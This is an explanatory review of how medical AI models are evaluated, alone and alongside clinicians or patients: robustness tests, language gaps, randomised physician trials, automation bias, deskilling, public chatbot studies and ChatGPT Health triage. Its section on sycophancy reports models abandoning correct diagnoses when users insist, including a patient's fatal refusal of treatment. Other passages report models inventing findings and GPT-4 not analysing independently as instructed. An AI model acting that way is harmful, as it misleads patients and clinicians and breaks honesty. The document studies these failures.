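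When Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues ran GPT-5 twice on their English cases, its median scores were 22.8 and 22.1 out of 24. These similar scores don't show that the model is stable, because two runs can have nearly the same average and still differ on individual patients.

A rewording test keeps the relevant facts and changes the rest of the text. The revised NOHARM test has ten variants of each case, with changes such as adding a past illness that specialists had judged irrelevant to the advice. The clinical search tools' worst scores across these variants held up better than those of the general-purpose models.

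Removing the answer options from a question can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, most of them small or older, on 1,035 cases with the findings spread over several messages. Average accuracy was 76.9% with answer options and 57.0% without them. On one set of exam cases, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 75.0%. The true drop may be larger, because two physicians who checked a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the answers that the automatic grader had accepted as correct.

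A reordering test changes the order of the findings in a case, for example by putting the blood results before the patient's history. The diagnosis should stay the same, but a model may settle on one early and interpret later findings to fit it. Fang and colleagues kept the findings in the same order, so their results don't show how much the order matters. A hospital can test this with little effort by reordering the findings in its own cases.

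### Languages and patient groups

Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues tested six models on 30 unpublished cases in both English and Polish. Professional translators translated the cases back to check that the meaning had not changed. Physicians scored each answer out of 24 for its diagnoses, reasoning, choice of tests and decision about hospital admission.

| Model | English lead over Polish (points) | Plausible range |
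|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 6.7 | 4.7 to 8.8 |
| Llama3.3 | 5.0 | 2.9 to 7.0 |
| Meditron3 | 4.6 | 2.5 to 6.6 |
| OpenBioLLM | 2.8 | 0.7 to 4.8 |
| Bielik | 0.4 | −1.7 to 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | −2.1 to 2.0 |

The gaps appeared mainly in the reasoning and the choice of tests. Qwen2.5 still named the right final diagnosis in 75% of the Polish cases, compared with 80% of the English ones, so an evaluation that checked only the diagnosis would have missed most of the problem. Training for a particular language did not make up for weaker general ability. Bielik, a Polish model, averaged 11.1 points in Polish, while GPT-5 averaged 19.3.

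By contrast, Xia found that the patient's manner of speaking made little difference. The study rewrote each case in six styles, including very polite speech, anxious speech, dialect and the plain language of someone with little education, and translated every version into English. It ran eight models three times on each version, for a total of 115,200 calls. Every version of a case contained the same facts, and the models received all the facts at once. For each of the five strongest models, accuracy varied by less than three percentage points between styles. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scored between 97.5% and 98.2% in Chinese.

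This is good evidence for the best models, but it is weaker than the paper's title implies. Xia had decided in advance to ignore differences of up to three points, but in five comparisons involving Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Sol, the plausible range exceeded that limit by as much as 1.83 points. The study's other main outcome, which Xia calls semantic similarity, measures only how many words or pairs of Chinese characters two answers share. The cases also covered only 35 common conditions, and the strongest models diagnosed nearly all of them correctly, so style had little chance to affect their accuracy.

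More importantly, the design removed one of the main ways in which speech could affect a diagnosis. A frightened patient may forget to mention when the pain began, but no details were lost this way in the study. Xia suggests that this explains why earlier research on conversations found that a patient's style did change the advice, since style in a conversation also affects what the model asks next. The result therefore supports using these models on complete records but offers little reassurance about chatbots that interview patients.

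The style of a message is also a poor stand-in for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. A hospital can test the effect of each by changing only that detail in a case and checking whether the advice changes. A doctor has to judge the results because some changes are correct. For example, chest pain is more likely to be a heart attack at 75 than at 25. The hospital can also compare error rates among real patients, but this takes large samples. If a tool catches 95 of 100 emergencies in one group and 90 of 100 in another, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

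### Invented findings and agreement with the user

A model may invent a finding, such as a stiff neck that nobody reported, even when the user expresses no opinion. It may also abandon a correct diagnosis because the user believes something else. These failures need separate tests because the second appears only when the user expresses an opinion.

To detect inventions, a reviewer compares every finding in the answer with the record. In the Seoul X-ray reports, invention rates ranged from 0.3% to 17.4% across models. For text, reviewers need a rule for borderline statements. For example, "no fever" is an invention if nobody took the patient's temperature, and it could lead a doctor to rule out an infection.

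Researchers call excessive agreement with a user sycophancy. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Joe Riley, a man with leukaemia whose chatbot supported his false belief that he had a rare complication. He refused the treatment his oncologist recommended, and by the time he agreed to it, it was too late to save him.

To measure this tendency, the researchers gave nine models 1,391 cases. After each model made a diagnosis, a simulated patient insisted on a different one for three turns without adding any medical information. On average, the models adopted the patient's incorrect diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative. For plausible alternatives, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the free models in two popular chatbots. Many models also switched to a third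 diagnosis that neither the model nor the patient had proposed at first. The table shows how often four of the models changed their leading diagnosis for any reason, and how often they accepted a disease the researchers had invented.

| Model | Changed diagnosis when the patient proposed a plausible alternative | Accepted a made-up disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
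| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

Mild disagreement alone, without the patient naming a disease, changed the leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average. Some of this is ordinary instability. After only a neutral question, GPT-5.6 Luna dropped 19.5% of the diagnoses in which it had expressed the highest confidence. Loss of accuracy is a fairer measure, because changing a wrong diagnosis does no harm. On exam-style cases with a plausible alternative, every model lost at least 11 percentage points of accuracy, and Gemma-3-27B lost 32. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, and a real patient might be less stubborn than the simulated one.

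In Fang and colleagues' study, models were less accurate when a wrong diagnosis came from experienced clinicians than when the same diagnosis came from neighbours with no medical training. The difference in final accuracy ranged from 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points, depending on the model, but the two messages also differed in other ways. When the researchers changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbours.

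Giving more weight to a clinician's opinion is generally sensible, and the models also became more accurate when more clinicians on a panel supported the right diagnosis. But that weighting makes a model less useful for a second opinion, so a doctor who wants an independent answer should ask for it before mentioning their own diagnosis.

### A checklist to agree before testing

The headache app described earlier already has limits on missed emergencies and needless visits. A fuller checklist, also written before testing, might look like this, though the figures are only examples.

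| Test | The app passes if |
|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | The upper end of the plausible range is below 5% |
| Needless referrals | It sends at most 300 of every 1,000 users to an emergency department needlessly |
| Confidence | At least 85% of its answers at 90% confidence or more are right |
| Repetition | At most 2% of emergencies get different advice in any of five runs |
| Rewording and reordering | Missed emergencies rise by at most one percentage point |
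| Mistaken belief | Missed emergencies rise by at most two points when the user insists it is only a migraine |
| Invented findings | At most 1% of replies mention a symptom that the user did not report |
| Languages and groups | Each one meets the first two limits separately |

The app should have to pass every line, because good calibration doesn't help someone whose brain bleed the app missed. The first line uses the upper end of the range so that an app can't pass by getting lucky on a small test. With 475 emergencies, an app that missed 14 would pass, since its true miss rate is probably below 4.5%. One that missed 19 would fail, although its measured rate is 4%. Even if reviewers find no invented symptoms in 100 replies, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

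Without the limit on needless referrals, an app could pass most of the other lines by sending everyone to an emergency department.

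## Testing clinicians who use the model

A model that meets every item on such a checklist can still do little good in a clinic. In most hospitals its answer goes to a clinician, who may reject good advice or follow bad advice, so researchers also have to test the clinician and the model together.

### Why a strong model need not make a strong team

Suppose a doctor and a model separately diagnose the same 100 patients:

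| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 56 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 24 | 10 |

The doctor alone is right about 66 patients and the model about 80. A doctor who always knew which answer to trust would be right about 90. But suppose the doctor accepts only half of the 24 suggestions that would correct a mistake, and gives up two of the ten right answers that differ from the model's. Adding the 56 patients that both get right, the total is 56 + 12 + 8, or 76, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the model. Even a doctor who never gave up a right answer would have to accept 15 of the 24 helpful suggestions to beat the model.

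The result therefore depends on how often clinicians accept advice that corrects them and how often they resist advice that misleads them. No test of the model alone can measure either rate. Improving one can worsen the other, because a doctor who trusts the model more will probably accept more of its advice, both good and bad.

### How the trials work

Most of these trials randomise physicians to work through the same set of vignettes with or without the model. Physicians vary in skill, so a small trial can end up with the better ones in one group by chance. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, randomised cases instead, so each of their 13 physicians had the tool for some patients and not for others. This mostly prevents differences in skill from skewing the comparison, but 13 people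 are a small sample of the profession, and a physician might carry a habit learned from the tool into later cases without it. In either design, answers from the same physician tend to resemble each other, so 250 cases from 50 physicians provide less evidence than 250 cases from 250 physicians.

The choice of comparator matters as much here as in tests of the model alone, because a control group with no help is much easier to outperform than one with the search engines and reference works physicians normally have. Giving the control group those resources shows whether the model adds anything.

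In some trials, physicians must write down a diagnosis before they see the model's answer. Researchers can then count how often physicians change their diagnosis, for better or worse. Writing it down first also makes physicians think about the case themselves before the model can influence them.

Physicians know whether they are using the model, but this can be hidden from the graders. Goh and colleagues removed the group labels from the answers and mixed GPT-4's own answers with the physicians'. Two physicians then graded each answer independently and discussed any large disagreement. A grader might still recognise a model's writing style in a long answer. The graders in the study by Cusacovich and colleagues saw only short lists of diagnoses, which reveal much less of that style.

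### The 2023 trial of GPT-4

Goh and colleagues ran their trial in November and December 2023 with 50 American physicians, 24 of whom were still in training. Each had an hour for up to six difficult cases. One group could use GPT-4, and the researchers told the control group not to use language models. Both groups could use their normal reference works and the internet. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was two percentage points, with a plausible range from four points worse to eight points better with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

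These scores mostly measure written reasoning, so GPT-4's 92% doesn't mean that it diagnosed 92% of the patients correctly. The final diagnosis earned at most 2 of the 19 points for each case. Most of the other points rewarded thorough written reasoning, which is easier for a model than for a hurried doctor, as in the tests of o1-preview. GPT-4's lead over the control group was also uncertain, with a plausible range of 2 to 30 percentage points, because it came from only three runs through the six cases.

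The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of a final diagnosis that was at least partly right, but the plausible range of 0.9 to 4.0 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The researchers suggested that the physicians didn't benefit more from GPT-4 because their prompts worked less well than the researchers' own carefully developed one. This is plausible, since 14 of the 50 physicians had used a language model at most once before. The physicians may also have clung to their first impressions or dismissed correct advice that contradicted them. Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

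A similar trial from the same period had a different result. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* gave 92 physicians five cases in stages and asked mainly what to do next. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those with only the usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so in this trial the physicians who used it did almost as well as the model alone. On the questions about diagnosis, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 12.1 percentage points.

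Some of the improvement came from longer answers. When the researchers adjusted for answer length, the overall gain fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. The scoring also did not penalise wrong statements, which favours long answers. A separate review found similar rates of potentially severe harm with GPT-4 (7.7%) and without it (7.5%).

### Later trials side by side

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve how physicians and the model work together. They reused the six cases and the scoring from the 2023 trial, and they instructed GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the physician's, list the disagreements and criticise each diagnosis. The 70 physicians took part in the winter of 2024–25. Some saw the model's opinion before giving their own and scored 85%. Others gave their own opinion first and scored 75%, which served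 as the comparison score. They then saw the model's opinion, could revise their answers, and scored 82%.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested 97 participants, mostly French kidney specialists, on up to ten complex kidney cases. After making their own diagnosis, participants in one group saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the participant's top three.

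In the spring 2025 study by Cusacovich and colleagues, Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The tool, which uses GPT-4o, listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions as the doctor and patient talked. Medsys AI, which makes the tool, is one of the institutions behind the study.

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language-model product with European certification. The trial used three published cases and involved 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. According to the trial's registry entry in Veeva's *Evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*, the control group could use anything except language models.

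| Trial | Control group could use | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (GPT-4) | Usual resources | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (customised GPT-4) | Usual resources | 75% | 85% or 82% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (GPT-5) | No aids | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues (GPT-4o) | No aids | 62.3% | 74.6% | Similar to the physicians |
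| Prof. Valmed trial | Anything but language models | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The first two rows show points for reasoning, and the next two show how often the right diagnosis was in the top three. For Prof. Valmed, only the first diagnosis counted. So you can compare percentages within a row, but not across all the rows.

Physicians took an average of 94 seconds per case with Prof. Valmed and 206 seconds without it. The tool may also have helped them consider a wider range of diagnoses. The right diagnosis was among their top three in 49.2% of cases, compared with 39.2% in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, consultations took 10.7% longer with the Spanish tool, and GPT-4 added about two minutes per case in the trial of patient care tasks.

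### Why the results differ

A tool can only help physicians if it provides correct information they lack. Prof. Valmed alone was no more accurate than the control group on the study's three cases, so an improvement among physicians using it would have been surprising. GPT-5 was right about twice as often as the unaided kidney specialists, so it had far more potential to improve their accuracy.

The two largest accuracy gains in the table also came from trials whose control groups had no aids. A doctor who can't look anything up will benefit from almost any source of information. Bentegeac and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of aids probably helped them find a benefit.

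How advice reaches physicians probably matters too. In the 2023 trial, physicians had to decide what to ask, whereas the kidney specialists received a ready-made suggestion and Everett and colleagues' physicians pasted in the whole case. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the new workflow, since the model alone did about as well as in 2023. This is reasonable, but their physicians also had more experience with language models and watched a demonstration of the tool first. Randomising physicians between an ordinary chatbot and a structured workflow would settle the question, but no trial in the table did this.

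Comparing the same physicians before and after they see a model's advice can overstate its benefit. In the Prof. Valmed trial, the control group was right in 35% of cases without the tool. Physicians in the tool's group went from 22% before using it to 33% afterwards, so their gain of 11 points did not put them ahead of the control group. Kidney specialists in the GPT-5 group were right 25.4% of the time before they saw its suggestion and 57.5% afterwards, while the control group was right 37.2% of the time. The specialists in the GPT-5 group may have tried less hard at first because they knew help was coming. Their improvement therefore overstates the benefit of GPT-5, and the randomised difference of about 20 points is a better estimate.

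The same problem affects Everett and colleagues' baseline. Part of the rise from 75% to 82% may come from a second look at the case. The 85% comes from different physicians, but those who set the 75% baseline also knew they would get another chance. According to the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the trial's main purpose was to compare the two workflows. The difference between them was three points, and its plausible range included zero.

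The kidney trial also measures most directly how often physicians accept good advice. In 178 answers, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected 85 of these and left 93, more than half, uncorrected. Nobody recorded why. Some participants may have considered the right diagnosis and rejected it for a bad reason, while others may have had no way to check a diagnosis they rarely see.

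Cusacovich and colleagues found that, with the tool, accuracy rose by 43.9 percentage points on the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter. These figures probably exaggerate the pattern, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that physicians in the same study had got wrong without the tool. A case could count as hard because a few physicians had bad luck with it, and the group with the tool would then look better on it even if the tool did nothing. The weakest physicians also seemed to gain the most, but the researchers measured ability in the same way. Still, a tool plausibly has little to add to a diagnosis that nearly everyone gets right, and could occasionally distract from it.

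All these trials used vignettes or simulated patients, and better answers there don't guarantee healthier patients, as the Kenyan trial mentioned earlier suggests.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. Ordinary trials measure it poorly because good models are seldom wrong. The kidney specialists changed only one of their 69 correct first answers to a wrong one after an incorrect suggestion from GPT-5, but GPT-5 was right 77% of the time, so they had few chances to be misled.

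Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately adding errors to the model's output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. For each of six cases, they could use their usual resources and choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

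Physicians who received only unaltered advice scored 84.9% for reasoning, while those who received some bad advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted loss was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. For the leading diagnosis, the loss was 18.3 points. These losses are averages over six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the loss came entirely from those three, it was about 28 points per flawed case for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

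No group in this trial worked without the model, so the result shows that wrong advice is much worse than right advice, but not how much worse it is than no advice. Half of the cases also contained planted errors, a far higher rate than a good model would produce. This could have made the physicians more suspicious as well as more often wrong.

Cusacovich and colleagues came closer to a comparison with no advice by hiding their tool's output from physicians in some consultations. When the tool's leading suggestions were wrong, physicians who saw them gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), and physicians who didn't see them did so in 19 of 47 (40%). Even without the tool, physicians would therefore have made many of the errors that look like blind trust. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the plausible range for the adjusted difference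 ran from about 3 percentage points fewer matching errors among physicians who saw the suggestions to 37 points more, so the study can't rule out a serious problem.

The losses in image reading can be even larger. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience gave only partial protection. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that further training in radiology protected against automation bias, although it tested only 20 trainees on written scenarios.

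Clinicians can also be misled when an AI fails to flag a problem. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British screening readers examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but its result is still worrying for language models because most of the severe errors in the NOHARM test were omissions.

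Wrong suggestions can mislead physicians even when no AI is involved. In a simulator trial, *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, 20 of 21 physicians reached the right diagnosis when given no initial suggestion, compared with 15 of 23 who were first given a wrong one. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same bad advice misled physicians about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Hospitals already deal with misleading referral letters and handovers, but a widely used model can repeat the same mistake to thousands of doctors.

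The effect may also be weaker in ordinary care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's report on the patient with notes by physicians who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers did not plant errors, so it doesn't show what the physicians would have done with a wrong report.

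### Whether warnings and training help

Evidence that explaining a model's predictions helps clinicians is mixed. The radiologists described in an earlier section became more accurate with coloured maps. By contrast, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which clinicians received predictions from deliberately biased imaging AI. Their accuracy was 61.7% with the predictions alone and 63.9% when explanations were added, a difference that was not statistically significant.

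Warnings about particular answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 trained physicians to see advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with or without warnings. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. The warning group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light based on the judgements of three other language models. The warnings raised physicians' scores by 7.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

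That is a useful gain from a simple measure, but planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect. Models are trained on much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. If all three checking models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would be green and the doctor would have even more reason to accept the wrong answer. The next test should use ChatGPT's own errors instead of planted ones.

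The evidence for training clinicians is weaker than it seems. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another Pakistani trial, with 60 physicians. Bentegeac and colleagues cite its results, 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without, as support for preparing users. But all 60 physicians had been trained, so the difference measures the effect of access to the model and can't show what training contributed. The trial with planted errors has the same limitation. It shows that trained physicians can still be badly misled, but untrained ones might have done worse.

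Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first can bias the model if it sees their answer. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of cases, the list it was meant to produce independently included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had entered them first, and 3% of the time when the model went first. It would be better to have the physician write down an answer and the software withhold it from the model until the model has finished its own.

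Among physicians who answered before consulting the model, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12. Most of the drops were a single point, but the scoring doesn't measure whether a lost point would have mattered to a patient.

### Loss of skill

Besides the harm to patients when doctors follow bad advice, regular use of AI might make doctors worse when they work without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy software that marks suspicious growths on video. This software is much closer to an image classifier than to a language model.

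Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The plausible range for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

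This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI may have differed between the two periods, or something else at the centres may have changed. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would last. Sánchez's search found no other direct study of lost skill, so nobody yet knows whether doctors who use a language model get worse at reasoning through a case.

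A loss of skill may be acceptable if the software is nearly always available. In a separate trial, detection software raised the share of colonoscopies with an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic with both that gain and the loss of skill seen in Poland would find more adenomas overall if its doctors used the software in at least 30% of procedures. This is a rough calculation from two different groups of patients, and it assumes that the software keeps working. A doctor who has lost the skill can't do the software's job during an outage or notice when an update makes the software worse.

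Training and workflow may limit any loss of skill. If doctors have to form their own diagnosis before they see the model's, they keep practising. Sánchez favours this and also suggests regularly checking how well doctors perform without AI. Both ideas are sensible, but no trial of either has followed doctors' skills over time. The kidney specialists' poor first answers are a reason for caution, since a doctor who expects help may write down the first diagnosis that comes to mind and get little practice from it.

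Students raise a different problem because they may never acquire the skill. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports that there is little research on automation bias this early in training. It describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI and then used a web application with a built-in chatbot.

### Is a doctor in charge enough?

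On this evidence, requiring a doctor's approval prevents some errors, but not reliably. Physicians in these studies rejected many wrong suggestions and often performed better with a model than without one. But in the Spanish simulation, physicians gave more than half of the tool's wrong suggestions as their own leading diagnosis. No trial has shown that doctors catch nearly all of a model's errors, so a hospital that counts on this is making an untested assumption.

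Doctors supervise a model best when they have evidence that it lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient can reject the model's diagnosis of appendicitis because the abdomen is soft and painless. A doctor who sees only the model's summary has little to check it against.

Careful supervision also uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save, because the doctor has to work through much of the case again. Prof. Valmed's users finished each case almost two minutes sooner, but their average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while only 33% of their leading diagnoses were right. They may have saved some of that time by doubting the answer less. Supervision may become harder as models improve, because a doctor who has seen 200 correct answers in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

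A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch a model's errors can measure how well they do it. Before using the model on patients, the hospital can give its doctors simulated cases with a mix of right and wrong advice and record how much of each they accept. With 100 wrong suggestions spread over 20 doctors, it could estimate the share they catch to within about ten percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the doctors differ a lot. If they catch 60%, a model that gives dangerous advice in 5% of cases would still mislead them in 2% of cases, and the hospital can decide whether that is better than the care its patients get now.

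## Testing patients who use a chatbot on their own

A doctor trained in diagnosis may notice when a chatbot's suggestion is wrong, but someone using a chatbot at home usually has nobody to catch its mistakes. Many people already use chatbots this way, so it matters whether they make better decisions with one than without.

### How many people ask, and what they do with the answers

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, a quarter said they use chatbots to find out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to see a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). According to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year.

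Many of these people also see a doctor. In a late 2025 survey, more than half of recent users said they researched health questions with AI before or after an appointment (West Health, 2026). Others use a chatbot instead. PBS (2026) describes a Texas woman on weight-loss injections who asks ChatGPT about her symptoms rather than calling her doctor. KFF found that most people who get health information from AI or social media are confident they can tell whether it is true, but few check it with a doctor or another source.

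For *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients to keep diaries for four weeks. The patients used chatbots to understand medical jargon, prepare for conversations with clinicians, negotiate treatment decisions and get emotional support. The researchers told them at the start that chatbots don't replace professional care, which may have made them more careful than most users. Neither the diaries nor the surveys can show how often the chatbots' answers were right.

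### The Oxford experiment

The best evidence on whether chatbots help comes from a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, the Oxford-led team gave 1,298 UK adults up to two written scenarios each and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants chose one of five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice.

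Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right option for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

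The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Model | Model's answer to the full scenario | Anywhere in the conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | At most 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | At most 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | At most 34.5% |

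The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that a little under half of its answers included one. It was also more likely to name a serious condition that needed ruling out.

Choosing where to go for help matters more than naming the disease, and the chatbots made no significant difference to that choice. About 43% of all participants' choices were right, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency. When given the full scenario, GPT-4o chose the right option 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 48.8%, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong advice.

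Bean and colleagues say on their web page that people were "better off using online searches" or their own judgement than using a chatbot. That is true for naming conditions, but they found no such advantage in deciding where to go for care.

### Where the information was lost

Some of the necessary information never reached the model. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of it. In seven of those, the participant later added more symptoms, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant given the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

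Two participants given the brain bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had said that the headache came on suddenly, though Bean and colleagues present the pair as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. GPT-4o should have asked the second participant how the headache started, and the stiff neck alone should have ruled out advice to rest.

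Information was also lost after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking the relevant suggestions. With GPT-4o, a relevant condition appeared in 65.7% of conversations but in at most 34.5% of final answers, so participants kept it at most about half the time.

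This second loss limits how much a better model can help. Suppose a new chatbot asked good enough questions to mention a relevant condition in 95% of conversations. If people still kept only half of those suggestions, about 48% of people would name a relevant condition, roughly the same as in the control group, which used search engines.

Tests without human participants did not predict these problems. For some conditions, the models scored above 80% on exam questions, while fewer than 20% of participants gave right answers. When GPT-4o played the patient in place of a person, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

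The study has important limits. All three models are now old, and participants paid £2.25 to imagine having a symptom such as a headache may try less hard than real patients. Real patients can also answer questions about their body that a written scenario doesn't cover. But they may be frightened or confused, and they don't have a tidy description of their symptoms to copy from.

### ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency

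OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judged how urgently patients needed care. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes, or 960 answers. The table covers the half of the vignettes that had a single right answer.

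| Right advice | Vignettes | Correct | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | 64.8% over-triaged |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | Few errors |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 23.1% wrong |
| Go to an emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% under-triaged |

The last row drew the most attention, but its four vignettes cover only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma cases in 28 of 32 answers and the ketoacidosis cases in 5 of 32. In an additional test of stroke, meningitis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and a torn aorta, it under-triaged in none of 128 answers. Including those answers would reduce the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies among its users,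 because the cases were not chosen to match what users have.

The asthma errors are still worrying. In one answer, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then treated the ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It identified the textbook emergencies but did badly when the danger lay in how the illness might develop.

When family or friends played down the symptoms, the advice changed in 13.3% of borderline answers, compared with 3.3% without such comments. Most of the changed advice was still within the range the doctors considered acceptable. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out important differences.

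The researchers also found that the banner directing people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line appeared inconsistently. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood results. Of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts for which the researchers report results, ten never triggered the banner. Normal blood results are no reason to withhold a crisis number, and this finding, unlike the asthma result, doesn't depend on how an emergency is defined.

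### The same cases in a different format

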